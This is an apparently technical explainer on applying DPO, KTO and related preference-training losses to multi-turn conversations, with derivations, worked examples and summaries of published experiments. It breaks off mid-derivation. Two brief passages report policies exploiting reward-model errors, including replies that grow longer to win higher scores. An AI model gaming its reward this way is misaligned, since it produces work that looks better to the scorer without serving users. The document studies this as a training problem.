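# Extending DPO, KTO and other single-turn preference methods to multi-turn dialogue

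## What changes when a preference method is applied to a conversation?

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat assistant. A person, or another model standing in for one, judges replies, and the developers adjust the language model to make the preferred kind more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single replies marked good or bad. Both methods start from a prompt and stop at a finished reply. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on that reply, and the model then replies again, so a reply that looked weak at first may turn out to be the one that made the rest go well.

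### Preferences, rewards and the KL penalty

The preference data in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset come from conversations. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a language model and ask it for help with any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, consisting of one history x (everything said so far), a preferred reply and a rejected one.

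People often disagree about which reply is better. Bai and colleagues' own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. So the usual model of a rater's choice is probabilistic. The Bradley-Terry rule assumes that every reply y to a history x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

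The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number, here the gap between two replies' scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparing two replies to the same conversation history doesn't show whether that history was a good one to reach.

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, an estimate of r. Developers train it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs. This loss is near zero when the preferred reply scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected reply scores higher.

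The reward model then serves to improve the policy, which is the language model under training, seen as a rule π that gives each possible reply a probability. Pushing the policy towards high scores and nothing else tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref, and maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

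over replies that the policy itself writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. A reply that the policy has made ten times as likely as before costs 2.3β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

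In an experiment relevant to the first reason, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two models. Both models' scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the target model scored the policy higher than the other model did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the target model's errors. It is less clear how much the penalty helps in practice. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001, with a divergence typically below 100, so it subtracted at most about a tenth of a point from the reward, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

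DPO optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, and its loss still includes the reference model.

### One reply or many

Most preference methods treat their task as a contextual bandit problem, in which the model sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward, and the episode ends. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this setup. The model replies to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates it with a prompt from Anthropic's data, in which a user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store. The question is the context, and the assistant's complete reply is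 the single action.

A conversation needs a more general model, the Markov decision process. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) defines it as follows.

1. The user opens with a message x₁, which is the first state.
2. The policy writes a reply y₁, which is the first action.
3. The user answers with x₂, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on everything said so far, including y₁. This is the transition.
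4. The new state is the whole history (x₁, y₁, x₂), and the policy writes y₂.
5. After H turns the conversation ends, and the complete trajectory receives one reward.

When H = 1, this reduces to the bandit setting. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, that with more turns a reply matters both for its immediate value to the user and for the histories it leads to. Their slightly more general formulation assigns a utility to every turn and maximizes the sum. A single reward at the end is the special case in which every turn but the last has zero utility.

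The KL penalty can be split by turn. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that the divergence between the conversations two policies produce is the expected sum of the policies' divergences at each turn. The user responds to a given conversation history in the same way under both policies, and so adds nothing to the divergence. The reward doesn't split this way, because it is a single number for all H replies, and the credit for it still has to be divided among them.

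In practice the two pictures are easy to confuse. Bai and colleagues use the vocabulary of the larger one, where each reply is a timestep and the full conversation is a trajectory, but their training looks more like the smaller one. They extracted the prompts from their comparisons and trained the policy to write one reply to each, with a score at the end of the reply.

### A vague request

Suppose a user types only "Who won the football final?" Some users mean American football and others mean soccer. The model can pick a sport and answer at once, or ask which sport the user means.

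Suppose a correct final answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and every extra turn subtracts 0.1. If half of the users mean each sport, an immediate answer scores 0.5 on average. If the model asks first and then answers correctly 95% of the time, it averages 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. But if nine users in ten mean soccer, answering immediately averages 0.9, slightly better than asking. So the right reply depends on how users would respond, and training should not aim for a policy that always asks. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, illustrates this with real models. Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 found the user's intention reasonably often, but high costs or penalties along the way left them with much lower overall rewards.

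A rater who sees only the first exchange has to compare a reply that contains an answer with one that doesn't. Lang and colleagues argue that such a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the model does with that reaction. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also suspect that raters are biased toward complete but presumptuous answers over incomplete questions. In their example, which uses the same ambiguous word, "football", GPT-4 and Gemini both assumed one meaning and answered.

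The bias is a conjecture, which Zhang and colleagues present as speculation. Some neighbouring evidence supports it. The InstructGPT labelers had instructions to infer what the user wanted and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, so the cases in which a question would have helped most were likely to drop out of the data. And when Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons, its three confident mistakes were all of one type. It preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. (People had written at least the worst of these examples by hand, and the model had learnt only from machine-written replies, which may explain part of the failure.)

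Raters who judge turn by turn do sometimes prefer a reply that asks a question, at least when the alternative is poor. PyTorch's *Preference Datasets*, a page of software documentation, reproduces a record from Anthropic's data in which a user wants to help a grandmother with a mobile phone problem. The preferred reply asks how it can help, and the rejected one offers vague advice about self-management. Unlike the InstructGPT labelers, Anthropic's crowdworkers had also written the user's messages themselves and knew what they meant. The strength of the bias is therefore uncertain, but even a perfectly fair rater at the first turn lacks information and has to guess how the conversation would have continued.

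Judging whole conversations removes the need to guess how a single reply will affect the rest of the conversation. Lang and colleagues mention a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks bad on its own but may be good as part of a strategy. The drawback is that one verdict on a long conversation gives little information about any particular reply in it.

### Training only the last reply

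Last-turn training, the most common way to apply a single-turn method to conversations, changes almost nothing about the method. It treats all the earlier turns as a long prompt and trains the model only on the final reply. According to Gao and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO to the Helpful and Harmless data this way.

The football example can be extended to three turns. The user asks the vague question, and the model asks which sport. The user says soccer, and the model asks whether they mean the men's or the women's tournament. The user says men's, and there are now two candidate replies, one naming the right team and one naming the wrong team.

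| Part of the record | Role | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages x₁, x₂, x₃ | history | none |
| Model's first reply y₁ (which sport?) | history | none |
| Model's second reply y₂ (which tournament?) | history | none |
| Third reply, right team | preferred reply | push towards higher probability |
| Third reply, wrong team | rejected reply | push towards lower probability |

Training code implements this with a mask. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the code stores a label for each token. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, every token of the user's question has the label −100, which means "ignore", while the tokens of the reply keep their own labels. The model still conditions on the masked text, but the loss has no term for predicting it.

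Another convention takes only the first message as the prompt and puts all the remaining messages under "preferred" or "rejected", as a developer describes in *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum. If the two versions of the conversation differ only in the last reply, this makes no difference to DPO, because its loss subtracts one version's score from the other's and the shared messages cancel. If the versions differ earlier, earlier replies also enter the loss, as do the user's messages unless the code masks them.

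So in the three-turn example, the two clarifying questions get no credit for the success of the conversation. Last-turn training can still include them, though. Rafailov and colleagues describe the dataset as 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of replies. Bai and colleagues' counts add up to about 162,000 comparisons, at roughly four per conversation, which suggests that each comparison became a separate transcript, cut off after the pair. The first clarifying question would then be the last reply in its own transcript. But the worker who labelled that transcript had not yet seen the second and third turns, which makes the label the least reliable judgement of that question.

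Long histories do not in themselves seem to be the difficulty. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation and about equally accurate on all later ones. A model can learn which reply raters prefer at any point in a conversation, but it does not learn this way how the conversation will go after that reply.

Another model wrote the earlier replies in the recorded histories, so the histories a model trains on differ from those it creates in use. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift. The harmlessness half of Anthropic's data is an extreme case. Workers had to choose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from it, so the later turns mostly follow bad replies. Bai and colleagues concluded that beyond the first turn their models never learnt what a sophisticated response to a harmful request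 looks like.

The original DPO experiments could not have shown any of these multi-turn effects, because Rafailov and colleagues tested only on conversations with one exchange, a task they called "single-turn dialogue". Tests with more turns can also miss them. Li and colleagues distinguish static tests, in which the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive ones, in which the model's reply changes what the user says next, and they place the widely used MT-Bench largely in the static group. If the model asks a clarifying question in a static test, it gets no answer because the user's next message is already written.

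Researchers can try to improve on last-turn training by changing the loss, the labels or the source of the conversations. A new loss can include all the model's replies in a conversation, so that a preference between two whole conversations affects every reply. New labels change how a single reply is judged but keep the same loss. For example, Zhang and colleagues have simulated users answer the model's clarifying question and see its next answer before deciding which first reply was better. Gao and colleagues change the source by replacing recorded conversations with new ones between the current policy and a simulated user, played by Llama-3.1-70B-it. They also change the loss, replacing DPO's with a regression on the difference between the final rewards of two conversations that share a beginning.

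## How do the single-turn methods and their online variants work?

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the exact solution to the KL-penalised reward problem relates each reply's reward to the policy's own probabilities, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. Most related methods keep some version of this idea and change the loss or the labels.

### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

Take one prompt x, and suppose for the moment that the reward r(x, y) of every possible reply is available. The policy that maximises the average reward less the KL penalty is

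π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equal probability and one has a reward one point higher. The best policy makes that reply 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

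*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. Dividing the objective by β gives log Z(x) minus the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*.

The formula cannot be used directly because computing Z(x) would require summing over every reply a language model might write. Rafailov and colleagues eliminate Z(x) as follows.

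1. They take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).
2. They insert this into the Bradley-Terry rule, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels.
3. They replace the unknown π* with the policy π in training, and look for the π that makes the raters' recorded choices most probable.

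This gives the DPO loss, which training minimises on average over the pairs:

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

The preferred reply is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. Each logarithm inside the square brackets is a reply's log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely the reply is under the policy than under the reference model. The gap is the difference between the two log-ratios.

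Partway through training, the preferred reply in a pair might have a log-ratio of +2, which means the policy is 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The rejected reply might have a log-ratio of −1, which makes the policy 0.37 times as likely to write it. The gap between the log-ratios is 3, so with β = 0.1 the policy's implied reward is 0.3 higher for the preferred reply than for the rejected one. σ(0.3) is 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the gap was zero and the loss was 0.693.

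Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight scales the step according to how badly the policy currently orders the pair. For the example pair, the weight is σ(−0.3), or 0.43, and it falls to 0.05 when the implied reward difference reaches 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so −1 and −4 give the same loss of 0.554 as +2 and −1, even though log-ratios of −1 and −4 mean the policy has made both replies less likely than before. Some developers therefore add a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred reply. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* and saw no benefit, which they attributed to the probabilities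 of their preferred replies hardly falling anyway.

When Z(x) cancels in DPO, so does anything else that depends only on the prompt. This is harmless when there is a single reply to choose. In a conversation, the prompt includes the history, so the cancellation removes how good it was to reach that history, which is part of what an earlier reply should get credit for. The cancellation also requires both replies in a pair to follow the same history.

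### When all the raters agree

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward. If every rater in the data chose the same reply, the best policy under DPO therefore gives the other reply zero probability, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that unanimous ratings are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer a reply, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and with only one rater the data are always unanimous. They argue that training with a separate reward model suffers less from this problem in practice, because the reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite scores needed to fit the data exactly.

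Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the probability that the policy's reply beats one from the dataset, less the KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always keeps some force. The loss is a square:

( gap − 1 / (2τ) )²

The parameter τ serves the same purpose as β. At τ = 0.1 the target for the gap is 5, so the example pair, with its gap of 3, has a loss of (3 − 5)² = 4. If the gap grew to 8, the IPO loss would be 9 and training would narrow the gap again. The DPO loss would be 0.371, and widening the gap further would still reduce that loss. The IPO loss used here is the one in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also multiply the square by τ, which does not change where the minimum is.

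To show the difference, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used a toy problem with three possible replies, a complete ranking of them, and a reference policy that gave each reply equal probability. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all its probability on the top reply at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. In a harder case with four replies, DPO favoured one that beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time. IPO favoured the reply that beat every rival 75% of the time. Neither case involved a language model, and stopping training early also limits overfitting. The tests therefore demonstrate the mechanism but don't establish how large its effect is in practice.

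IPO's optimal policy depends on which competing replies the dataset contains, since a reply's chance of winning depends on what it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses an exact formula for that policy, in which the reference model appears separately from the sampling of replies, which online training changes.

Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback, or SLiC-HF, also stops at a certain gap. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line and then stays at zero:

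max( 0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x) ) − λ · log π(y_target | x)

Once the log-probability of the preferred reply exceeds that of the rejected reply by δ, the first term is zero and the pair has no further effect. The second term trains the policy to imitate a target text, which is either taken from the earlier supervised data or chosen as the best of the model's own candidates. This term keeps the policy near its starting point, so no frozen reference copy has to be kept in memory. Calandriello and colleagues use a version with log-ratios, max(0, 1 − τ · gap), which gives the example pair a loss of 0.7 at τ = 0.1.

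Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model this way to summarise Reddit posts. In 66% of comparisons, people preferred its summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model. However, its summaries were longer, at 37 words against 33, and the two models did about equally well when their summaries were of similar length.

Conversation length affects IPO and SLiC-HF because log-probabilities add up over the model's replies. Ten replies with a gap of 3 each have a total gap of 30, far above IPO's target of 5. Training on the total would pull the replies back towards the reference model, even though each reply's own gap is below the target. DPO has a milder form of the same problem. At a total gap of 30, its loss is 0.05, and the conversation has almost no influence on further training.

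### One verdict per reply

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without pairs. They start from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, and losses weigh on them more heavily than equal gains. In KTO the outcome is a reply's log-ratio, and the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the replies the policy writes. The loss for one reply is

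- λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β · (log-ratio − z₀) ) ] if the label is "good"
- λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β · (z₀ − log-ratio) ) ] if the label is "bad"

With β = 0.1, both weights at 1 and z₀ at zero, the preferred reply from the example has a loss of 0.450 and the rejected one 0.475. Neither calculation needs the other reply. If z₀ were 2, the preferred reply would be no more favoured than the policy's typical output, and its loss would rise to 0.5. Raising probabilities indiscriminately also raises z₀, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good replies.

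Measuring z₀ exactly would require constantly drawing new samples. KTO instead uses a biased estimate that takes little compute. It pairs each reply in a training batch with another example's prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

KTO can work with few good replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good replies in one dataset, raised λ_D to about 13 to compensate, and still got a better Llama-7B model than with DPO on all the data. They also trained Mistral-7B with only one reply per prompt, so that no hidden pairs remained. With 72% less training data than DPO, the KTO model beat the dataset's target replies in 63% of comparisons, against 60% for DPO. The error margins of nearly four points overlap, so it is safer to conclude that KTO matched DPO. The difference was larger on a mathematics test, where KTO scored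 53.5 and DPO 40.0 from the same starting model and data.

Because of the sigmoid in KTO's loss, a reply whose log-ratio lies far from z₀ has almost no effect on training. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but KTO may also ignore difficult examples that the policy should learn from.

KTO's main advantage for conversations is that it doesn't need paired data. Two conversations that begin alike soon contain different user messages, so their later replies no longer answer the same history. A single conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is much easier to collect. The same difference holds for the multi-turn versions of the two losses, since M-DPO needs pairs and M-KTO doesn't. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that when they skipped the usual supervised stage, DPO produced models that rambled and made up entire conversations, while KTO kept replies at roughly their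 earlier length.

### Averaging over tokens

In DPO, a reply's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. A 200-token reply reaches a log-ratio of 3 with an average shift of 0.015 per token, while a 20-token reply needs 0.15. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drop the reference model and average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead.

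ORPO combines preference training with the supervised stage that normally comes before it. Its loss adds two terms:

−log p(y_w) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ] ), with odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

Here p(y) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the reply. The first term is the standard supervised loss on the preferred reply. If p is 0.5 for the preferred reply and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the preference term is 0.51 before multiplying by λ.

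SimPO keeps DPO's logistic form and adds a required lead γ:

−log σ( β · [average log-probability of y_w] − β · [average log-probability of y_l] − γ )

Suppose one reply has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and another has 100 tokens with an average of −0.5. The totals are −20 and −50, so the model is far more likely to write the first reply word for word, but SimPO ranks the second higher because it uses the average log-probability. SimPO's loss also has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so how far the policy moves has to be limited through the learning rate and the length of training.

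Dropping the reference model saves memory, but the evidence on quality is mixed. *ORPO* (2024) reports that the method's win rate against DPO, as judged by a reward model, grew with model size. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' mathematics test, ORPO scored 36.5, below DPO and below a KTO variant without a reference model, which scored 47.5.

ORPO and SimPO average log-probabilities over tokens, so applying them to a conversation with several replies requires deciding whether longer replies should count for more. Suppose a conversation contains a clarifying question of 10 tokens and an answer of 300. Averaging over the whole conversation gives the question about 3% of the weight, while averaging within each reply first gives the two replies equal weight.

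### Numerical targets

A preference label doesn't show how much better the preferred reply was. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and REBEL, a method that regresses on relative rewards, instead fit the policy to numerical targets.

SPPO works in rounds. At the start of a round, the developers freeze the current policy as π_t and have it write several replies to each prompt. A preference model then estimates P, the probability that a given reply beats another reply from π_t. The loss for each reply is

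( log[ π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ] − η · (P − 1/2) )²

With η = 10, a reply that wins 80% of the time has a target log-ratio of +3, and one that wins 30% of the time has a target of −2. Z(x) doesn't cancel because each reply is fitted to its own target instead of being compared with a second reply. SPPO therefore replaces log Z(x) with the constant η/2, which produces the 1/2 in the formula.

REBEL goes back to two replies per prompt, and a reward model scores both. The loss is

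( gap / η − [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] )²

where the gap is relative to the policy at the start of the round. The algebra is that of DPO, with 1/η in place of β, and Z(x) cancels again. For the example pair, with η = 10 and a reward difference of 1, the loss is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the preferred reply had scored only 0.1 higher, the gap of 3 would already be too wide and training would narrow it to 1. DPO would treat the two cases alike.

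The losses of 0.554, 4 and 0.49 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Minimizing any of them would widen the example pair's gap, up to 5 for IPO, up to 10 for REBEL, and without limit for DPO.

Numerical rewards suit conversations because the outcome is often a number. In the football example, asking which sport the user meant scored 0.35 higher on average than answering immediately. REBEL could use that difference, while a preference label would record only which response was better. Gao and colleagues' regression extends REBEL to many turns.

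| Method | Data needed | Reference model | Treatment of length | Feature that matters over several replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | preference pairs | frozen starting model | sum over tokens | pairing |
| IPO | preference pairs | frozen starting model | sum, with a fixed target | length |
| SLiC-HF | preference pairs and target texts | none; imitation instead | sum, with a fixed threshold | length |
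| KTO | single replies marked good or bad | frozen starting model | sum over tokens | pairing (needs none) |
| ORPO | preference pairs | none | average over tokens | length |
| SimPO | preference pairs | none | average over tokens | length |
| SPPO | a win probability for each reply | policy from the previous round | sum over tokens | numerical reward |
| REBEL | two replies with a reward each | policy from the previous round | sum over tokens | numerical reward |

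### New replies during training

The losses for pairs and for single verdicts can all use a fixed dataset of recorded replies. But as training continues, the policy's replies become less like the recorded ones. Online variants instead label new replies that the policy writes during training, while the prompts still come from a dataset. In a conversation, combining recorded histories with new replies would count as mixed training. For a single prompt, mixed and online training are the same because the policy doesn't influence the user's opening message.

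*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a loop.

1. The current policy writes several replies to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. The DPO loss updates the policy on these pairs.
5. The loop starts again with the updated policy.

This brings back the reward model that DPO had made unnecessary. In DPO with online AI feedback, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) credits to Guo and colleagues (2024), another language model judges which of the policy's replies is better.

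Iterative DPO generates new replies less often. The policy writes a large batch of replies and trains on all of it before writing the next. Lanchantin and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues (2023) among those who got much stronger results this way than with offline DPO. A recipe in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) uses three rounds. An 8-billion-parameter preference model labels the new replies in each round, and the training data also includes half of a fixed preference dataset. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* calls such methods only partly online, because developers collect the data in batches after each model update and may include replies that the current policy didn't write.

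Calandriello and colleagues studied what happens to IPO when both replies come from the current policy. Offline IPO looks for a policy that beats a fixed opponent, namely whatever wrote the dataset. In the online version the opponent is the policy itself and improves along with it. They prove that the loss settles at a Nash equilibrium, a policy that is its own best opponent once the KL penalty counts. In formula form,

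π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( P(y beats π) / τ )

with π on both sides. Online DPO generally settles elsewhere. If only two replies are possible, the two methods share a resting point only when raters are split evenly. If the Bradley-Terry rule holds, the solution of the original reward problem is a resting point for online DPO just as it is for offline DPO. So under that assumption fresh replies don't change DPO's goal, and any benefit has to come from getting closer to it with limited data.

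IPO-MD, from the same paper, is intermediate between offline and online IPO. It draws each reply y with probability proportional to π(y)^(1−α) · π_ref(y)^α. At α = 0 this is online IPO. A larger α keeps the training replies closer to the reference model, which can make learning steadier. "MD" stands for mirror descent, the optimisation method from which Calandriello and colleagues took the idea.

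### What fresh replies add

In an early comparison, Zhao and colleagues used SLiC-HF to train one summarisation model on people's recorded preferences between other models' summaries, and a second on the starting model's own summaries, which a ranking model had put in order. The second model's training converged, while the first model's output kept getting longer. When they stopped training at the best point, however, the difference in quality was small. The ranking model rated the first model's summaries above human-written ones 82.9% of the time, and the second model's 86.2% of the time. The second model had an advantage because the same ranking model had labelled its training data. When a different model supplied the labels, the figure was 82.4%.

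Lanchantin and colleagues ran a more direct test. They started every version from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and within DPO they mainly varied s, the number of training steps between updates of the model copy that writes the replies. At s = 1 the copy is always current and training is fully online. In the offline version, the starting model writes every reply. They call training with values in between semi-online. The value of s may not account for every difference between the DPO versions, because they kept the reference model fixed in some runs and updated it along with the copy in others. They also included GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of replies and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

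They did this for two separate tasks. In the first, the models answered opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model ranked the replies. In the second, the models solved mathematics problems and a program checked the answers. In the table, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are tests of general instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for ArenaHard. Math500 is a set of mathematics problems.

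| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (%), corrected for length | ArenaHard score | Math500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model in every column, and the versions with fresh replies improved on offline DPO. The gain was much larger for open-ended instructions than for mathematics. Semi-online training came close to fully online training in two of the three columns. In mathematics, s = 100 did as well as s = 1, but on the WildChat task Lanchantin and colleagues found s = 100 too unstable to use. Online DPO and GRPO each did better in some comparisons, so the choice between these two losses seems to matter less than it might appear when the replies are fresh.

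Some of the gain on open-ended instructions may come from the policy exploiting the reward model. Replies got longer during online training because the reward model gives long replies higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version to keep, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length, so length alone is unlikely to explain a difference of thirty points. Online training on WildChat prompts also lowered the model's Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. In mathematics training, the policy's choice of words became much less varied in every version with fresh replies. All the results come from one starting model, and none of the training conversations went past the first reply.

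Researchers don't agree on why fresh replies help. Wenbo Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of iterative DPO's advantage to the separate preference model that labels the new replies. Based on controlled experiments, Zhang proposes training such a model on the recorded pairs and then distilling its estimated probabilities into the policy, without generating new replies. The preference model can't fully explain Lanchantin and colleagues' results, because their offline and online versions used the same reward model or answer checker and still showed a gap. Both the labels and the fresh replies could well contribute, since most comparisons of iterative with offline DPO change them together.

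Fresh replies may also help more at some stages of training than at others. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) finds that the kind of replies DPO needs changes during training, and notes that some developers start with other models' replies and later switch to the policy's own. One plausible reason is that a weak policy rarely writes a reply worth preferring. In the mathematics runs, for example, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip any problem for which all the policy's answers were wrong, because there was no preferred reply.

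If the copy that writes the replies can lag ten steps behind, as in semi-online training, many machines can write replies in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to be especially attractive for large models, for which writing replies takes a lot of compute. They also think semi-online training can work for agents, since the model can keep updating while long tasks are running. Conversations with a simulated user also involve waiting, because the model can't write its second reply until the user has answered the first.

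## Why does the single-turn derivation fail when the user's replies are unpredictable?

The cancellation of log Z(x) in DPO requires both replies to follow the same history, and two complete conversations share only their first message.

### Where the cancellation breaks

In the football example, the assistant might ask which sport the user means in one conversation and guess in the other. By the second turn, one history contains the word "soccer" and the other contains a complaint that the guess was wrong. If DPO's formula for the best policy is applied at every turn, each reply contributes its own Z(s), which depends on the history s. The first-turn values cancel between the two conversations, but the later ones don't. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, trace DPO's trouble with multi-turn tasks to this dependence. Even if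 Z were the same for every history, the values wouldn't fully cancel if one conversation had more turns, a point that *SDPO* (2025) also makes for social dialogue.

Another approach is to treat the whole conversation as one long reply. Its probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for its replies and the user's probabilities for the messages. The user's probabilities cancel between policy and reference model, as they do in the KL penalty, which leaves DPO's loss with a sum over replies:

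−log σ( β · [ sum of log-ratios in the preferred conversation − sum of log-ratios in the rejected one ] )

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) writes down this loss and shows that it doesn't always lead to the best policy. DPO's formula describes an ideal distribution over entire conversations, in which high-reward conversations are more likely than under the reference model. Some of those conversations have high reward because the user happened to give a helpful answer. The ideal distribution makes such answers more frequent, which no policy can do because it only chooses its own replies.

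### The luck term

To find out what goes wrong, Xiong and colleagues solve the KL-penalised problem backwards from the last turn, using two quantities. The value V(s) is the highest average of final reward minus future KL penalties that a policy can achieve from history s. The Q-value Q(s, y) is the same average once the policy has given reply y.

1. At the last turn nothing follows the reply, so Q is simply the final reward r.
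2. At any earlier turn, Q(s, y) is the average of V over the histories that the user's next message might produce.
3. The best policy has the same form as in DPO, with Q(s, y) in place of the reward and Z(s) in place of Z(x).
4. The value of a history is V(s) = β · log Z(s), so β times a reply's log-ratio equals Q(s, y) − V(s).

Adding up the last equation over all H turns gives

r = β · (sum of log-ratios) + V(x₁) + sum over turns 1 to H − 1 of [ V(next history) − average V(next history) ]

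The loss compares the sums of log-ratios for two conversations. V(x₁) depends only on the opening message, so it cancels when both conversations begin with the same one. The loss leaves out the remaining sum, which is due to luck. That sum measures how much better or worse each user message left the conversation than could have been expected when the policy replied.

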